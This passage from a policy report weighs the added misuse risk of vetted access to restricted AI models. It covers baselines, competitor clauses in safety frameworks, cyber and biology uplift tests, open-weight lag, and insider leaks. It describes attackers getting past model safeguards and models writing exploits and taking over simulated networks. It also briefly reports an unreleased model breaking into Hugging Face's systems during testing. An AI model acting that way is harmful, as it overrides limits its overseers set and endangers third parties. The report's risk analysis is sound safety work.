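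Risk can also accumulate because each new model raises the baseline for the next, as Bengio and colleagues warned about successive model releases. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before, ten models would raise it from 10% to 30%. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

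A fixed baseline would stop the second kind of accumulation. To control the first, a developer could limit the total extra successes it will accept from all grants, and count each new grant against that limit. In the example, a limit of 0.1 extra successes per six months would allow about 440 organizations.

To set such a limit, a developer must say how much risk it will tolerate, and companies do this badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

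### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can change the estimated added risk by a factor of ten, as the worked example showed. Five baselines come up in arguments about vetted access. The table applies them to the example's 0.225 unstopped attempts, again with invented chances of success. Released models have two rows, one assuming their safeguards hold and one assuming they fail.

| Baseline | Attacker's chance of success | Extra successes from access |
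|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 0.056 |
| Released models, safeguards holding | 10% | 0.045 |
| Released models, safeguards bypassed | 28% | 0.0045 |
| Open-weight models | 20% | 0.0225 |
| Model kept inside the developer | Same as with the best tool outsiders can use | Depends on that tool |
| A rival's restricted model | 30% | 0 |

Comparing a model with a world without AI shows how much risk AI has added in total. Companies often use a similar comparison to decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's corresponding level refers to a baseline without generative AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's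 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions a world with only the best models of 2023.

These baselines are fixed, so they prevent the slow drift described above. They are less useful for deciding whether to give one bank access, because most of the difference between 2021 and a late-2026 model comes from models that are already public, and refusing the bank won't undo it.

Many attackers, like ordinary people, use released models with their safeguards in place. Using these models as the baseline overstates the added risk from anyone who can get around the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable in June.

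The safest assumption is that a determined attacker has open-weight models, since neither the models' safeguards nor their developers can stop misuse for long. But Williams and colleagues observe that switching from a closed model to an open one can be relatively difficult for a malicious user, because it takes computing power and setup work. An attacker's real baseline may therefore be weaker than the best open-weight model's benchmark results suggest.

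When an outside organization such as a bank applies for access, the right comparison is with keeping the model inside the developer, because that is the developer's actual alternative. The developer's employees can misuse the model, and spies may steal it from the developer's servers, whether or not the bank gets access. Those risks are large, but they cancel out in the comparison. The added risk is the difference between the risk from a bank employee with the unreleased model and the risk from the same employee with the best tool already available to them.

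In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its main biological threat involved large numbers of people with an unguarded model, so the relatively few employees capable of stealing one would not affect the risk much. This supports the view that giving a short list of vetted biologists access adds little risk. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where one skilled person can do a lot of damage, or for a programme with thousands of users.

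Using a rival's restricted model as the baseline gives the lowest estimate of added risk. This baseline is also the easiest to misapply, because it is valid only for people who can already use that model. If a bank's security team already has GPT-5.5-Cyber, a dishonest engineer on the team may gain little from also having Mythos. But a criminal who steals the engineer's Mythos login had neither model before, so the rival's model is irrelevant when estimating the added risk from leaks.

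All of these baselines except the fixed ones change during the period of access. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief time in which defenders may have an advantage before offensive capabilities spread. If public models raised an attacker's chance of success steadily from 10% to 28% over the six months, the average rise from vetted access would be 11 points instead of 20, and the total would be about 0.025. Most of the added risk and most of the advantage to defenders would fall in the first three months.

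### Rivals in company safety frameworks

A company's safety framework sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what safeguards it will apply to models that have them. As of October 2025, thirteen organizations had published one, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them explicitly or implicitly measured marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company that does this could treat a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

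The clearest provision is OpenAI's. The company added it in April 2025, and critics objected to it at once, Fortune (2025) reported. It depends on OpenAI's two danger levels. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open a new route with no precedent. The clause works as follows:

1. Another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
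2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on certain conditions. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

These conditions are fairly demanding, but they don't apply to OpenAI's ordinary decisions, which also take rivals into account. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, which it judges from available public evidence about their safeguards. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore change the outcome without the announcement that the marginal-risk clause requires.

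A competitor's vetted-access programme would probably not trigger the clause, by OpenAI's reasoning. Its framework lists "trust-based access" as a safeguard in its own right, on the claim that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to approved defenders would count as this kind of safeguard. An open-weight release of an equally capable model would be a much clearer trigger.

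The clause may not last, because OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would change the framework to reflect what future models can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connected the decision to an unreleased model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, during testing, and to signs that another model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the framework of April 2025, so OpenAI had apparently not made the update first.

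Anthropic has changed its approach more. Its October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less, but now starts from weaker ones and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

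The July 2026 version has rules for arguing from marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because others pose the same risk, it must explain the decision in a public Risk Report. The report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what part the comparison played in the decision, what benefits Anthropic expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small.

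Competitors can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them. If a competitor introduces a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it. If every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay its own models until it does at least as well.

The thresholds in the July version cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. This is a large gap for vetted access, because cyberattacks are the main misuse risk of the Mythos programmes.

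The other companies' provisions are shorter and vaguer.

| Company | Version | How other models enter |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.0, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | The critical threshold depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
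| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift over other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Some of this wording may be out of date. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta is among the companies that have published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute still judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

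### The companies' case

OpenAI argues that its safeguards can achieve less when a competitor's model lacks them. If anyone can already get dangerous help elsewhere, refusing to give it prevents little harm and may annoy many honest users.

Anthropic argues more broadly that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused development to build safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

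Williams and Freund largely accept this. They were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but later decided that honesty about its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They also thought the old escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On his reading, Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

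When deciding on a single application, a developer can similarly argue that turning the bank away would achieve little because the bank would go to a competitor. That may well be true, but only if the competitor has an equally capable model and would approve the bank, and the developer usually can't be sure of either.

### GovAI's objections

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is a generally sensible measure but object to using competitors as the baseline. They write that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They find a partial parallel in biosecurity, where the risk added by one more laboratory may seem fairly low when several already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while AI developers mostly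 are not.

Their main practical objection is that the claim is very hard to verify. A company that wants to lower its safeguards has to establish that the competitor's model has passed the danger threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would not raise the total risk. Companies struggle to make such judgments even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them.

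The problem is worse for restricted models. Anthropic could support its defence of Fable with tests on competitors' models only because it had access to them. It can't test a competitor's restricted model unless the competitor agrees. The safeguards are even less visible, since many of them in a vetted programme are contracts, background checks and logs. Testers can't find out how carefully OpenAI checks its partners, for example, by prompting its models.

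Even with perfect information, total misuse risk would stay the same only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three:

- Malicious users know about the competitor's risky model. Many may not, and may use a better-known model instead. If the company behind the better-known model lowers its safeguards, it reaches people whom the competitor's model never would have.
- They can switch to it easily. This is probably true in most cases, but not when it means moving from a familiar hosted model to an open one.
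- They gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models have different strengths and a user can combine them.

In the worked example, an engineer might have a 30% chance of success with either of two restricted models alone and a 35% chance with both. If the developer of one model used the other model as its baseline and assumed that combining them gave no benefit, it would report no increase when the true increase was 5 percentage points.

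The last objection is that standards could fall over time if each company measures itself against its competitors, because the least careful company sets the baseline for all. This could happen quickly, if one company abandons a safeguard and the rest follow, or slowly, if each company makes a small reduction that looks harmless by itself. Stelling and colleagues also worry that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only partly answers this objection, because a company can stay slightly more protective than a competitor and still end up with weak safeguards if both lower their standards.

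Vetted access can also add risk that no company counts. Suppose a bank's engineer has a 10% chance of succeeding at a harmful task with public models and a 30% chance with either Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted model, or with both. Each company can correctly say that its own access adds nothing, because the engineer already has the other's model. Together, though, the two grants have raised the engineer's chance by 20 percentage points.

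Williams and colleagues describe a similar case from the law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working in that mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every owner liable. The equivalent for AI access would be to assess all the restricted models available to the same people together, against a baseline in which they have none. Neither developer can easily do this alone. The US government is better placed to do it because it now has a say in who gets both companies' models.

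## How much more can an attacker do with an unreleased model than with released ones?

The worked example assumed that an unreleased model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 30%. Tests of real models give some idea of the size of the rise for cyberattacks. The evidence for biological attacks is thinner, and the main trials compared models with the internet, not with each other.

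### Greater capability and fewer refusals

Developers have restricted some models because they are more capable and others because they refuse less. GPT-5.5-Cyber belongs almost entirely to the second group, as OpenAI intended. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its capabilities. Its ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks was a primary reason Anthropic limited it to Project Glasswing, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

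Safeguards were also a factor in that decision. In June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet.

An attacker's gain from using an unreleased model is the sum of what they gain from its greater capability and from its fewer refusals, and the share from each depends on the attacker. In the earlier example, someone who can't get past the safeguards of released models gains 20 percentage points from the unreleased model, 18 of them from fewer refusals. Someone who can get past those safeguards starts from 28% and gains only 2 points.

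Most of the tests below measure capability alone. For example, in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models before comparing them with Mythos Preview. This compares the models' capabilities fairly, but it understates what Mythos Preview would add for an attacker whose only alternative is a public model that refuses to help.

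### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Mythos Preview's lead over public models was much larger in writing exploits than in the earlier steps.

Anthropic published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The public model Opus 4.6 had found flaws there but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

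The same team ran models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched.

These results took little human effort. The instructions were essentially a paragraph asking the model to find a security flaw, and the model worked alone in an isolated environment. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

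In May, Cheng and colleagues added results from two new benchmarks led by university researchers. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with the patch for each. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of them, meaning it could run any code inside the engine. No other model did this in the standard set-up, though one did so twice with a proprietary set of tools. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws and a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

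Xiao and colleagues then tested the models on patches. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack machines that have not yet updated. The researchers gave each model three tries at 18 Firefox patches and 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, the strongest public model in the test.

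| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: trigger the flaw | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: write a working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows: trigger the flaw | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: take full control of the machine | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at triggering the flaws but far worse at the last step. An attacker who needed only one exploit for Firefox's engine could have got it from either model, but an attacker who wanted control of a Windows machine could have got it only from Mythos Preview, at least within three tries. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. On Microsoft's usual timetable for automatic updates, all eight would have been ready before any machine received the patch.

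None of this measures success in a real attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine outside the browser, and ExploitGym's main results come from runs with common defences switched off. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in impressive results, and outsiders could not check most of its first results because it kept the details of unpatched flaws secret. In April, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The university benchmarks are easier to trust because their designers, rather than Anthropic, set the tasks. The ExploitBench researchers also verified the records of Anthropic's runs.

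### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

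AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and compared it with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This is close to the comparison that a vetted-access decision needs, because it sets a restricted model against one that anyone could use. But with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide in Mythos Preview's favour almost one time in five.

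The models' results differed more clearly on "Cooling Tower", a harder simulation that focuses on industrial systems. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy to show a difference. Even with a tight limit on how much text the models could process, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI lifted the limit.

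These networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. An outside criminal may not be able to get that initial access, but the bank's dishonest engineer already has a login to the bank's network.

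### Attempts to reproduce the findings with smaller models

The security start-up AISLE tried to show that Mythos Preview was less special than it looked. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and asked small, cheap models to assess it. One of Anthropic's leading examples was an overflow in FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight models spotted it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the full chain of errors, while another declared the code robust.

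The experiment gave models the right function and explained where its input comes from, so they didn't have to find the function among thousands of files. Fort acknowledges this and argues that a well-designed system would narrow down the search. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model.

At a reader's suggestion, AISLE later tested six of the models three times each on the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the code as safe all three times, and three of the models never did. A model that reports a flaw in any code it is given will also report the real ones, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

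The small models also fell short on exploitation. The FreeBSD overflow leaves room for only about 300 bytes of attack code, and the full attack needs more than 1,000. Mythos Preview got around this limit by splitting its attack across 15 requests, which no small model proposed. Several suggested other methods that looked plausible, but AISLE did not run them.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased. The studies are good evidence that a skilled person could already get useful analysis from public models in April, but they don't show that those models could find and exploit the flaws without help.

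### Epoch AI's review

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research organization Epoch AI in June 2026, combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

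Both models came out in April, so these estimates put the restricted model three or four months of ordinary progress ahead of the best public one. The seven-month figure is its lead over the trend. The intervals overlap, so the true lead over the public model could be smaller or much larger.

The review also explains why informed people disagreed about Mythos Preview. Some early comparisons used a weaker, earlier version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

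Epoch AI could not say how large the practical advance in finding flaws was. Glasswing's partners reported far more flaws after April, but they also had usage credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The best counterexample to a large advance is curl, heavily checked software that developers had already scanned with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with finding six of 18 flaws that curl had recently disclosed.

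Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's real advantages in this part of the work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those advantages save defenders a lot of checking but probably help an attacker less, since an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was only modestly better. On the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and the public Opus 4.8 16.6%. If real attacks resembled that test, the capability difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in June would have been about 20 percentage points. The worked example uses the same figure, but real attacks differ too much from the test to treat the match as more than a coincidence.

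### Biology

In February 2026 researchers published two studies of whether language models help beginners with biology, and the results point in different directions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind, in which beginners worked in a physical laboratory with or without language models from mid-2025. The prespecified main outcome was completing a sequence of tasks that imitate reverse genetics, the techniques for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to the models made no measurable difference to this outcome, but few people in either group finished the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models did help people complete one of the tasks, cell culture, in less time and with fewer attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single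 model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants worked only on computers. Beginners with ordinary internet access got about 5% of the tasks right, and those who also had language models got more than 17%. The study's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so it looks somewhat larger than the difference in accuracy. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The only exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which beginners did about equally well with or without models. Beginners with models often came close to human experts or beat them.

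| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Beginners | No language model | No measurable gain on the main outcome, some gain in cell culture |
| Computer tasks | Beginners | Internet only | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |

Both studies used a no-AI baseline, so neither compared a new model with an older one. To measure the capability difference, researchers would need to compare a group using the best released model with a group using the unreleased one. To measure the safeguard difference, they would also need to compare people using the same model with and without its biology safeguards. The safeguard difference could be the larger of the two, given how strict Fable's biology safeguards were in August.

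The weak laboratory result is also not very reassuring about vetted life scientists, because they already have the laboratory skills that the beginners lacked. A model that only improves reading and planning may do little for a beginner but a lot for someone who can carry out the plan, and the studies did not test this possibility.

### How long the difference lasts

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant the beginning of December at the earliest. It also warned that rivals might release such models without safeguards against misuse.

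Anthropic ended most of the capability difference a week after the forecast by releasing Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. From then on, except during the suspension that month, anyone who could get past those safeguards could use roughly the same capabilities as a Glasswing partner.

The forecast matters most for open-weight models, which were still well behind the frontier in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in its tests. The US testing body CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed US models.

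Later that month the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on benchmarks including ExploitBench (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, and the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

This had changed by December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and became open-weight in November. No open-weight model had reached this level before. AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but did not modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the tasks.

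*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network with no login, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did, although their average progress was similar. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42.

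The estimates of the lag differ with the test.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks, July | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI's new simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI's index of general capability, 2026 | Best at each time | 4 months on average |

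The cyber-index estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the general estimate comes from a separate analysis by Epoch AI.

The forecast therefore looks about right, and a little cautious for attacks on simulated networks, where one open-weight model caught up with Mythos 5 within six months. A second may be close. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that in November the testing company Vals found a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek only slightly behind Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI restricts. But Anthropic had predicted that "many" companies would catch up, and these examples cover only two companies.

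AISI's December tests also left out exploit development, where Mythos Preview had its greatest lead. Epoch AI's cyber index, which consists mostly of exploit tests, shows one of the longest lags in the table. Open-weight models may therefore still be some way behind on the ability that worried Anthropic most.

A released model that catches up with Mythos 5 can still trail the newer models that vetted users have now. AISI's hardest network has no planted route in, and a security review had found no way to break into it. Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed all 12 of their attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. An attacker with the newest model may do little better than one with Kimi K3.1 Pro against a weakly defended company, but the newest model could be the only one that works against a well-defended company.

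The capability difference lasts four to seven months for any one model, but it returns whenever vetted users get a new one. The safeguard difference lasts only until an open-weight model can do the same task, since such a model may not refuse any requests, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. A developer that approves an organization for a year and keeps giving it the latest model should assume that some capability difference will remain all year.

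### Novices, skilled criminals and states

The easiest argument to make is that novices gain the most. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on another machine overnight, and had a complete working exploit by morning. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with a few thousand dollars and no special expertise can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. But the Anthropic engineers were professional programmers at an AI company, and their experience is an anecdote with no comparison group.

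A working exploit is also only part of an attack. The table below splits an attack into two stages, writing the exploit and doing everything else, and multiplies their chances of success. For the novice and the criminal, the exploit figures are the shares of Firefox patches that Opus 4.8 (11%) and Mythos Preview (44%) exploited. The models worked without human help in that test, so a novice and an expert should get similar results. The other numbers in the table are invented.

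| Attacker | Exploit, released model | Exploit, unreleased model | Everything else | Rise in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 11% | 44% | 5% | 1.7 points |
| Skilled criminal | 11% | 44% | 50% | 17 points |
| State with its own experts | 90% | 95% | 80% | 4 points |

The skilled criminal gains ten times as much as the novice because only the exploit was missing. Criminals who can already choose targets, get malicious code onto a machine and stay hidden have often had to wait for someone else to write the exploit. Xiao and colleagues say that scarce expertise has held up this step more than any other. In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. A 2020 study by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. An attacker who needs only hours can reach many more machines before their owners update them.

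This ranking could change, because the models are also improving at everything else. AISI's simulated networks test those later stages, and Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes complete them alone. If a model raised the novice's 5% to 50%, the novice would gain as much from a better exploit writer as the criminal does. Novices far outnumber skilled criminals, but few would pass vetting, so they matter mainly if access leaks.

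Even experts can gain new capabilities from an unreleased model. For one V8 flaw, public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. A designer of ExploitBench and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach it used and dismissed it as too complex. An attacker may get only one attempt at a target, so a more reliable exploit is valuable even to people who already have a working one.

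States with large hacking teams probably gain least on ordinary targets, where their own people would succeed anyway. They may gain more on well-secured networks, where even experts can fail and where Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro made no progress. A state trying to break into such a network would have little use for an open-weight model or an old Mythos login. It would want access to the newest restricted model before other models caught up.

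## Would vetted organizations or their staff misuse the access?

The simplest way for a state to get access to the newest restricted model may be to pay someone who already has a login. That rogue employee would be breaking the employer's rules and would have to hide it from colleagues. An institution can also use a model harmfully as a matter of policy, and then its staff are following the rules. A bank wants to catch a rogue employee as much as the developer does, but an agency that uses a model for mass surveillance will not report that use to the developer.

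### The public record

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of an approved user deliberately misusing a restricted AI model.

Some vetted users have lost access, but apparently for reasons other than misuse. The export-control order of June 2026 cut off Mythos 5 for everyone, although nobody had accused Glasswing's members of anything. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's agency ENISA lost its access.

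In August, five researchers lost access to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program. OpenAI called it a technical error, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Losing access is therefore poor evidence that someone misused it.

The clean record is also weak evidence of good behaviour. Project Glasswing is only eight months old, and nobody involved has much reason to publicize a case. A bank that caught an engineer misusing Mythos might prefer to dismiss them quietly, and a developer that disclosed the case would reveal a failure of its own vetting. Intelligence agencies disclose even less. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), testimony for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that government secrecy prevents even people who sue agencies from learning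 how those agencies use AI for surveillance and data analysis.

The absence of public misuse cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. Suppose 5,000 people had all used Mythos for six months, and every serious attempt at misuse had become public. Finding no public cases would then rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 830 people per year. If just one attempt in five became public, the limit would be about 1 in 170. The worked example assumed 1 in 10,000, so the true rate could be several times higher than that and there would probably still be no public cases.

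### Leaks from other trusted groups

Older systems of trusted access have had more time to go wrong, and three of them have each had at least one serious breach that investigators blamed on someone they trusted. Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws in its software before it publishes the fixes. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. A US Army laboratory in Maryland keeps anthrax bacteria for research on vaccines.

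| Case | Firms or people trusted | What got out | Time before anyone named a culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2012 | About 100 firms (2025 figure) | Code demonstrating one flaw | About two months |
| Microsoft SharePoint, 2025 | About 100 firms | Possibly details of several flaws | No culprit named |
| Trenchant, 2022–2025 | Not public | At least eight exploit components | About three years |
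| Anthrax letters, 2001 | More than 100 people | Anthrax spores | Nearly seven years |

### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft started its Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 so that security companies could have protections ready when it announced a flaw. Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive technical details of the flaws. Until 2025, all partners could also receive proof-of-concept code.

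In March 2012, code for exploiting a flaw in Windows' Remote Desktop appeared publicly soon after Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code seemed to match what it had sent to its partners. The other obvious suspect was the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, and which had received the work of the researcher who found this one. It denied the leak, and SecurityWeek reported that the published code contained markers used by Microsoft's own security team.

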